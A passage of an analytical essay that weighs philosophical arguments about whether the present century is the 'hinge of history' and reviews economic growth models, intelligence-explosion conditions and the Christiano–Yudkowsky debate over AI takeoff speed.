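Fixed levels of this kind are the best reply to the argument from the curve, since human ability doesn't double every few years. If machine ability doubles every year and is now a thousandth of ours, it will match ours in about ten years and be a thousand times greater ten years after that.

A date can be unique without being important, though. Machines have already overtaken people at many tasks, including arithmetic, chess (in 1997) and Go (in 2016). Each of these events could happen only once, and none changed much outside its own field. The argument from the curve removes one bad reason for thinking that the present is special, but there may still be good ones.

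### Parfit's hinge of history

Philosophers have debated a much stronger claim about the present. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history," and he had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He reasoned that humanity might soon destroy itself, but that if it acted wisely for a few centuries, its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

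Parfit never defended the claim at length in print. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that it is probably false. He describes two views that could support it. The first, which he calls the Time of Perils view after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that people have acquired the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom or the distant settlements that would protect them. The second, the Value Lock-In view, is that some technology will soon allow whoever controls it to fix their values for the rest of history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expect that technology to be an AI more intelligent than people.

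MacAskill wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so waiting looks attractive unless the present offers much better opportunities than the future will. He therefore defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it.

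MacAskill's definition of influence depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might have had the chance to change the whole future of the species without any way of realising it. By this definition that person had little influence, although the time could still have been pivotal.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, in a civilisation that will one day have an astronomical number of members. He suggests that "the very most influential" could mean the top million.

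### How unlikely is it?

MacAskill's first argument begins with the prior, the probability we should give the claim before looking at specific evidence. He uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives. The prior probability that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. Likewise, someone in a population of n people has a prior probability of m/n of being among the m most influential.

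The next step is to estimate n. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people. If humanity settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with that many people at each, there would be 10^24. The prior for being among the top million would be one in a million trillion. MacAskill also gives a much more cautious figure of 100 trillion people, which gives a prior of 1 in 100 million.

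Evidence can raise a low prior. The usual way to work out by how much is to multiply the odds by the Bayes factor, which measures how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To go from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the odds have to rise from 1 : 99,999,999 to 1 : 9. The required factor is

99,999,999 / 9 ≈ 11.1 million

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. For comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the conventional threshold of statistical significance multiplies the odds by about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Multiplying the odds by 11 million would take 15 independent trials like that, or four independent pieces of decisive evidence. The case for the hinge of history consists of informal arguments about technologies that don't exist yet, and these arguments are far from independent because they share many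 assumptions.

MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. A low probability alone is not enough to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when someone deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if an argument concludes that we are among the most influential people of all time, the best explanation may be that the argument is wrong. He points to two biases: events around us are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

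Suppose that one ordinary century in a hundred produces arguments for its own importance as persuasive as ours, for instance because a new religion or a world war seems to decide everything. Our arguments then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, however convincing we find them, and would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to at most about 1 in a million.

### Ord's prior for early times

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that no available evidence was likely to meet such a high standard, but he objected to the standard itself. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and if either comes early, it prevents everything that would have come later. The chance that such an event first happens in a given century must therefore fall as we look further ahead, so Ord argued that a prior that treats all centuries alike is wrong.

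Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that an event has the same chance in every period, that this chance could equally well be anything between 0 and 1, and that the event has not happened in n periods. The chance that it happens in the next period is then

1/(n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in human lives instead of years. By his estimate, a century at today's population amounts to about a twentieth of all human life so far, which raises the chance to around 5 percent. He liked the Jeffreys prior better, a variant that halves the chance to 2.5 percent.

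Raising the probability from 5 percent to 10 percent requires evidence that multiplies the odds by only 2.1, while reaching 10 percent from MacAskill's prior requires evidence that multiplies them by 11 million. Most of the dispute is therefore about which prior to use, and little of it is about the evidence on AI or engineered viruses.

MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. The result depends heavily on whom we count and when we start counting, and the method would have predicted that the most influential people had very probably lived already. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is 1 in 2,001, and Ord conceded that this reflects poorly on the rule.

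The two philosophers were also assigning probabilities to different claims. Among three people, Laplace's rule gives the first a chance of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12, which add up to 3/4. The missing quarter makes sense for an event that may never happen, but one of the three people must be the most influential. So the rule is reasonable for estimating when a catastrophe might strike, but not for MacAskill's question, which was about ranking people. Whether a period is pivotal depends partly on such catastrophes, so a prior that favours early times is more appropriate here than a uniform one, though its exact numbers deserve little trust.

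### Mogensen on random sampling

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), a reply to MacAskill, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption but argues that MacAskill applied it to the wrong claim. Parfit called the present the most dangerous period because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy. If we knew that version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because extinction would not be about to happen.

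Mogensen therefore considers a version in which the future population is large only on average across the ways the future might go. Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions. If we knew N, the prior for being among the top million would be 1/N. Since we don't, we average 1/N over the possibilities, which gives E(1/N), where E stands for the expected value. This can differ greatly from 1/E(N), which we would get by averaging the population first.

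Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, and a 90 percent chance that 10^24 people are still to come. The average population is then about 9 × 10^23, and dividing a million by it gives roughly 1 in 10^18. The correct calculation is

0.1 × (10^6 / 7.7 × 10^9) + 0.9 × (10^6 / 10^24) ≈ 1.3 × 10^−5

or about 1 in 77,000. As Mogensen notes, this is thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

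The correction has an even larger effect if we compare centuries instead of people. If this century is the last, it is the most influential one that remains, because there are no others. A 10 percent chance of extinction this century therefore gives a prior of at least 10 percent. But almost all of that probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The probability that we are among the top million and have 10^24 successors is still below 1 in 10^18, as MacAskill said. Mogensen has shown that this number doesn't count against Parfit, who never claimed to know that the successors would exist.

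### Does the argument prove too much?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that such a prior would let us settle questions about nuclear war or disease without studying either. An early version of MacAskill's argument gave humanity a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If every century carries the same risk of extinction r, then

(1 − r)^(10^10) = 0.0001

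which makes r about one in a billion. Nobody could reach such a confident conclusion about nuclear weapons by counting centuries.

The problem remains even if only one century is dangerous and the rest of the future is safe. For humanity to have a 0.01 percent chance of surviving ten billion centuries, at most about 9,200 of them can have an extinction risk as high as 0.1 percent. Anyone who thinks nuclear war alone poses that much risk this century must already place it among the most dangerous one in a million. MacAskill later reworded the argument to assume a long future from the start, and Shlegeris agreed that this objection no longer applied. But the rewording exposed the argument to Mogensen's complaint that it changes the subject.

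Shlegeris also thought that MacAskill had misidentified what is surprising. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10^24 are still to come, it is astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion, but we seem to be. Roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so if the most influential century is an early one, the chance that it is ours is about one in ten. Almost all of the improbability comes from being early, which MacAskill accepts, and very little from being influential. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* similarly argues that someone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy much later than he does must still believe that we live remarkably near the beginning.

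This leaves three possibilities. The future may be short, we may be wrong to think we are early (some philosophers take seriously the idea that we live in a computer simulation of the past), or we may really be early and should expect to be unusual in other ways too. Only the first two support the view that the present is ordinary, and neither is reassuring.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and any given sum of money is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. Economic growth is also unusually fast, which he considers the best argument that we live at the most influential time. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within the surrounding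 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that gives each one 0.1 percent. In 2019, MacAskill put the probability for this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, but warned that the figures felt made up.

Another critic, Greg Lewis, noticed a tension in these numbers. Going from 1 in 100 million to 0.1 percent raises the odds about 100,000-fold. MacAskill accepted that increase because of informal considerations about planets and growth, yet doubted that informal arguments about AI or viruses could justify even a factor of 100. The two probabilities concern slightly different claims, one about people and the other about a century, so the exact factor is uncertain. Lewis still seems right that if informal reasoning can justify such a large increase, the low prior alone can't rule out the smaller one that remains.

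### Influence that keeps rising

MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence has grown over time, mostly because they know more, and that knowledge will keep growing, so later people will have more influence than we do. This argument doesn't depend on priors.

MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves and thought that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. This person had never heard of the risk from asteroids, could have done nothing about it, and probably regarded slavery and torture as natural. MacAskill would prefer that such a person pass money on to us instead of trying to improve the distant future directly. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 or 1970, since scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s.

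If influence rises from each generation to the next as people learn more, each generation is the most influential so far, and the next one overtakes it. The present could be the peak only if the rise stopped now, and there is no sign that people are about to stop learning. Suppose you have a 60 percent chance of choosing the right use for some money, and your successor, knowing more, has an 80 percent chance. If the right choice does one unit of good and the wrong one does none, the expected good is 0.6 units if you spend the money and 0.8 if your successor does, which favors passing it on.

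The argument about influence resembles the argument from the curve about technology. In both, the present is one point on a trend that includes everyone before us and will continue after us.

Mogensen finds it surprising that influence would rise over time, because people can affect everything that comes after them but nothing that came before. He traces the result to MacAskill's definition of influence, which leaves out the good that people can do by investing. The line between spending and investing is unclear. Recruiting people who care about the distant future counts as investing, but shaping the values of one's time through a religion apparently counts as spending. If investing means using resources for a distant benefit, then everything done for the long-run future is an investment, and there is no choice left between spending and investing.

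He also points out that a donor needs to know the difference in value between spending and investing. Suppose a unit of money could do 1 unit of good in 1600 and can do 10 today, whether people spend it or invest it. Influence has risen tenfold, but there is still no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill's examples show that people in 1600 would have spent badly, but not that they would have invested well. Someone who thought slavery natural might have founded a trust to promote it.

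Shlegeris accepted that influence is probably still rising, and thought that the year somebody builds the first superintelligence would matter more than the present one. But he argued that the rise can't last long if it comes from growing danger. At a risk of 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is about 0.004 percent. A civilisation with a very long future must therefore bring its risk close to zero fairly early. After that, people will have less opportunity to prevent extinction, however much they know. The inductive argument is convincing about knowledge, but influence also depends on how much is still undecided, which can fall.

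### What MacAskill has said since 2025

MacAskill has since moved far from his earlier position. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the "outside view" assume that broad trends will continue and that we are unlikely to live at a crucial time. Those who take the "inside view" examine the underlying mechanisms, and sometimes find that if a basic trend continues, a broader one must change. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to be interrupted.

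MacAskill had been informally checking which approach predicted better, and he thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He also told 80,000 Hours that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". Investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If AI took 1 percent of the economy's output and that share doubled every two years, it would pass 100 percent in less than 14 years, so the pace has to slow before then. The argument from the curve leaves out fixed levels like the size of the economy.

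*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make decisions that are hard to reverse. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how well the future could go. If so, at most one later century can be expected to remove more. MacAskill's view that choices made now can have permanent effects is also defended in *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026). That view is separate from the question of how fast AI improves.

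His change of mind is significant because he knows the sceptical arguments better than almost anyone, but it is limited evidence. He admitted that he kept no formal score, and said that the most accurate forecasters in prediction tournaments often disagree with him. The cases he lists are also successes in predicting what a virus or a technology would do. They make it more believable that powerful AI will arrive soon, but give little evidence about whether people's decisions at that point will matter more than decisions at other times.

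### A much weaker claim

A period can be pivotal without being the most influential ever, since it only has to stand out from most others of similar length. The table below shows how much this weaker requirement changes MacAskill's first argument. Each prior comes from treating all people or all centuries alike, and the last column gives the Bayes factor needed to bring the probability to one half.

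| Claim | Prior | Factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million |
| This is the most influential of ten million centuries | 1 in 10 million | about 10 million |
| This century is in the top 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| This is the most influential of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | 9 |
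| This century is in the top 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 9 |

Ordinary historical evidence can raise the odds by a factor of 9, and sometimes 99. So the astronomical numbers that give the argument its force have no bearing on whether the present is pivotal in the weaker sense. The inductive argument also loses its force, because if each century has more influence than the one before, the present is already more influential than any past century and can be pivotal even if the next one matters more.

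MacAskill anticipated a retreat to a weaker claim and gave two answers. First, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of AI implies that we are approaching the most important event of all time, so anyone who rejects the strong claim has to reject that account. Second, donors who can send money to a more influential century should do so, even if the present one is highly influential. Both answers are fair, but the second applies only to resources that people can save. A government that has to decide this year whether to sign a treaty can't leave the decision to a later century.

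The suspicion of bias holds up better than any other part of the case. Suppose one period in ten is pivotal, and people in every pivotal period notice signs of it. How much we learn from such signs depends on how often people in ordinary periods see equally persuasive ones.

| Share of ordinary periods with equally persuasive signs | Chance that a period with such signs is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
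| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

If people nearly always think they live at a decisive time, the fact that many think so today is almost no evidence that we do. MacAskill gave a few examples of misplaced alarm about new technologies, such as the bicycle and the train, but he called them anecdotes and wanted somebody to study the question properly. Without such a study, we can't say which row of the table applies to us.

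As an example of how the present can seem more important than it is, MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Li Si was almost certainly exaggerating, but he may well have been right that his time was pivotal, since Qin did conquer its rivals and its king became the first emperor of a unified China in 221 BC.

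## The case that a pivotal period must break the trend

Qin's victory settled who ruled China, but it hardly changed how fast the economy grew. People who think a pivotal period must break the trend would count it as only a change of rulers. For them, the pivotal periods are the ones that changed the growth rate, as farming and industry did.

The case starts with compounding. An economy that grows by 0.1 percent a year is 22 percent larger after 200 years, while one that grows by 2 percent a year is more than 50 times larger. A conquest or constitution that doesn't change the growth rate can redistribute wealth, but over a few centuries the growth rate has far more effect on how much wealth there is.

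### The feedback equation

Most of the formal work behind this view uses one equation:

dA/dt = c · A^φ

A is the level of something that helps produce more of itself, such as technology, and dA/dt is its gain per unit of time. The constant c is positive. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(φ−1). As A rises, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays the same if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

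To solve the equation, we collect the A terms on one side, which gives A^(−φ) dA = c dt, and integrate from the starting value A₀. For any φ other than 1, the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ) · c · t]^(1/(1−φ))

and for φ = 1 it is

A(t) = A₀ · e^(ct)

Below 1, A grows like a power of time. It follows a straight line when φ is 0 and roughly the square of time when φ is 0.5. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, the term (1−φ) is negative, so the bracket shrinks until it reaches zero at

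T = 1 / ((φ−1) · c · A₀^(φ−1))

At that date A becomes infinite. With φ = 2 the solution is the hyperbola whose doubling times keep halving.

In the next table, A always starts at 1 and grows at first by 7 percent a year.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 64 |
| 100 | 20 | 202 | 1,097 | 169,351 | no value |
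| 150 | 39 | 1,311 | 36,316 | no value | no value |

The loop produces steady exponential growth only if φ is exactly 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if a real process had exactly that value. When a technology has grown exponentially for decades, it is more likely that φ is below 1 and people have kept increasing funding and the number of researchers at a constant percentage rate. The smooth trend then depends on those increases continuing.

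The exponent also determines what happens to a head start. Suppose somebody doubles A in year 0. With φ = 0.5, the advantage fades, and after a century A is only 19 percent higher than it would have been. With φ = 1, A stays twice as high permanently. With φ = 1.5, the final date moves from year 29 to year 20, and the ratio of A between the two histories grows without limit.

This is a better argument for the third view than compounding alone. If growth is exactly exponential, a boost of a given percentage has the same percentage effect whenever it comes, so no period offers more influence over A than any other. A period can offer more only if φ differs from 1 or changes. But the argument applies only to the level of A, not to choices about who controls a technology.

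### A forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast from this equation was that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960. They reasoned that crowding slows population growth among fruit flies in a bottle because the flies compete for food, whereas people communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore be better at keeping its members alive, and grow faster.

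They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is the feedback equation with φ at about 2.01. The model typically deviated from the estimates by only about 7 percent, and in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms calls it surprisingly accurate. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the doomsday date to within 30 years.

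The table compares the formula's values with the actual population at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For almost three decades the forecast looked too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2000 the real population had fallen below the curve, and by 2025 the formula gave almost 12 times the real population. The original article gave the final date a margin of 5.5 years either way, but even the latest date in that range, with the rest of the formula unchanged, gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

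There are two common explanations of the failure. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes it to the lack of any limit on resources in the model, while the fact-checking outlet Faktoje (2024) points to falling birth rates, which have slowed population growth since the 1960s. The evidence favours Faktoje's explanation, because birth rates fell earliest in rich countries, where food was plentiful. The feedback depended on better technology leading to more surviving children. That link ended once richer parents chose smaller families, and no fit to the earlier data could have shown when this would happen.

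The date was also less certain than a margin of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well too if the exponent in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

The economist Michael Kremer gave this kind of curve a firmer basis in 1993. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful and that everyone else can copy it, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that food limits the population, so better technology soon leads to more people rather than richer ones. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which makes φ equal to 2.

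According to a comment in the forum thread *Modeling the human trajectory*, Kremer's model fits the record well from a million years ago until a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped turning higher incomes into more children. Kremer adjusted the model to allow for this. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off after the last ice age. The larger regions, which had started with more people, were more densely populated by 1500, as the model implies.

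In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman looked for the same pattern in the value of everything the world produces. That value has grown faster than exponentially, on average, over the millennia. In 2019 the world produced $74 trillion of goods and services, twice as much as in 2000, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), lets random shocks carry over into later growth, so a plague changes the whole path and not just one data point. The fitted model gives a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

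That forecast requires growth to depart sharply from its recent record. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to list how long each successive doubling of world output took from the year 0: about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the next doubling should have taken less than 15 years. It took 20, ending in 1995, and the one after that was no faster.

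Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the acceleration and its end with a feedback loop. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output led to more labour, capital and technology, which all raised output again. When birth rates fell, extra output stopped producing extra workers. Without that part of the loop, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

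If AI systems can do the work of people, companies can spend extra output on more of them, and the number of workers will again depend on output. Growth above 30 percent a year, which Davidson calls explosive, would double output in under three years. This feedback between output and workers is probably the best historical reason to expect AI to break the trend, since its loss stopped the last acceleration and AI might bring it back. That still depends on AI replacing labour across most of the economy, because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit output from the rest.

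### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same history can also look like a few long exponentials joined by short transitions. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming, and has doubled about every 15 years under industry.

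Hanson gives the clearest version of the view that pivotal periods break the trend. In his account, growth is exponential within a growth mode, and no century stands out. Only the transitions between modes do, and each made growth roughly a hundred times faster.

Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 280 and industry by about 60. If a new mode brought a similar change, output would double every three weeks at the farming factor or every three months at the industry factor. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, with the change coming within about 50 years. The paper's abstract gives a doubling time measured in days, but says that history only "weakly suggests" this. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the conclusion depends on the next transition resembling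 the earlier ones, of which there have been only two.

Nobody can say with confidence whether Hanson's steps or Roodman's continuous acceleration describes the past better. Estimates of output in the year 1 may be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide a change in the growth rate or create a false one. One participant in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the series at length, concedes that the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to help much. The participant adds that an analyst who draws a curve and treats every deviation as error can fit even the Manhattan skyline.

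### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would be a break of this kind inside AI research. AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so some feedback exists. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by researchers at an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback, while others mean feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential. The note recommends asking how strong the feedback is, which in the equation means asking whether φ is above 1.

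Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI has tried to measure this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find.

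If R stayed fixed, φ would be 1 − β, which is below 1, and progress would slow down. Better AI can prevent this only by increasing R. Suppose R grows in proportion to A^m in the long run. Then φ is 1 − β + λm, which exceeds 1 if λm is greater than β.

Tadepalli's main contribution is to work out m when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power are both fixed. AI can then add to research in two ways. Its efficiency, the work it gets out of a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, rises in proportion to A^η. Its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, rises as the share left to humans shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The slower of these two improvements determines m, so an explosion requires both

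λη > β

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need humans become a bottleneck. When AI can do 90 percent of tasks, unlimited computing power could raise research output about 370-fold at Tadepalli's main value of σ, 0.61, but only tenfold if σ were 0. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do nearly everything, but the same computers have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

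Tadepalli then divides the speed of each improvement by the speed at which research has expanded. A ratio above 1 meets the condition. Staffing at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates give a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software rather than more computing power, and estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the work it couldn't do before. These figures give a capability ratio of about 3.5.

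None of these inputs is known precisely, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent reflects the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he warns against reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. The range for efficiency growth matters more than all the others combined. His four sources for it range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

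The model also leaves out large influences in both directions. It omits researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could stall progress even if AI supplied unlimited ideas. It counts AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only more efficient, and it excludes the possibility that AI takes over research completely. Given these gaps, a result so close to one half mostly shows that the question can't be settled with existing data.

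An explosion near Tadepalli's central estimate would also start slowly. In his model, each 1 percent increase in cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by 0.07 percent (the smaller ratio, 1.07, minus 1). Doubling cumulative research would make progress only about 5 percent faster. The acceleration would sustain itself, but for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

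Toby Ord doubts that such models establish a finite date at which growth reaches infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that this can happen only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. If training a new model always took at least a week, there could never be more than 52 generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential. A quantity that went from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in equal time steps would have an ever-rising growth rate but never become infinite.

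### Naam on diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden leap.

In his blog essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarises Naam's main arguments. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in its ability speeds research up by less than the last, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign of an acceleration, but Smith cites METR's later finding of one inside Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but similarly find that each unit of it has become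 more expensive.

Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely without ruling it out. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as efficient, its research workforce doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. All the doublings after the first would fit into three years. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

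In the extreme case, the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of ability, so ability grows only slightly faster than a straight line. A Princeton CITP post suggests that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings less and less improvement. The post presents this as a possibility that defenders of the intelligence explosion have to rule out, and gives no measurement for AI research.

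Naam's estimate that the loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger need not conflict with Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07, because the two describe different situations. Naam starts from what AI contributes to research now, while Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, when AI does nearly all of the research. A loop can be weak while people still do most of the work and become strong later, so Naam's figure is better evidence about the next year or two than about the next ten.

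Naam's figure also rests on uncertain estimates. His chart of the loop's strength draws on a model that two of METR's researchers developed with seven other economists. In their note, the two researchers call their estimates of the model's parameters "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and Naam's conclusion depends most on that relationship. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and asks for better data, as they do.

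Two of Naam's later essays bear on parts of Tadepalli's model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large teams of AI agents bring dramatic gains. That amounts to a low λ, which weakens both conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that AI handles far shorter tasks inside companies than extrapolations from METR's tests suggest. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's model, which uses only the growth rate of the time horizon. Naam says the gap is widening, which would lower the capability ratio, but that condition would fail only if the time horizon grew less than a third as fast as Tadepalli assumes.

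Until the autumn of 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. He also points out that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. The comparison is plausible for making code run faster, which a test can check in minutes. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can judge only by training a large model, because the AI's own speed doesn't shorten the training time.

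### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

If AI does break the trend, the change could come gradually or all at once. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this for years, most fully in a written exchange in 2021. Yudkowsky had already argued that the change would be sudden in a debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

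Christiano proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Slow" refers only to this order of events, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times as fast as the world economy has ever grown for long.

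Christiano's main argument is that before anybody builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse one will already be valuable, and companies will use it everywhere they can. Because many companies will be looking for improvements, a single project will find few large, easy gains left. Progress and the economy will therefore speed up together over several years.

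Yudkowsky replies that evolution produced a sudden change of this kind. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans built cities and went to the Moon. A modest improvement in design may therefore carry AI past a threshold that earlier systems gave little sign of. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on output small until shortly before it becomes powerful enough to take over, so the four-year doubling may never happen.

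The two also disagree about what the human case shows. Christiano answers that natural selection had not been favoring technological ability in apes, and that the jump came when it began to. AI companies already pursue useful abilities as hard as they can, so a similar surprise is less likely. This is a good reply for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but it is weaker for an ability that nobody is measuring.

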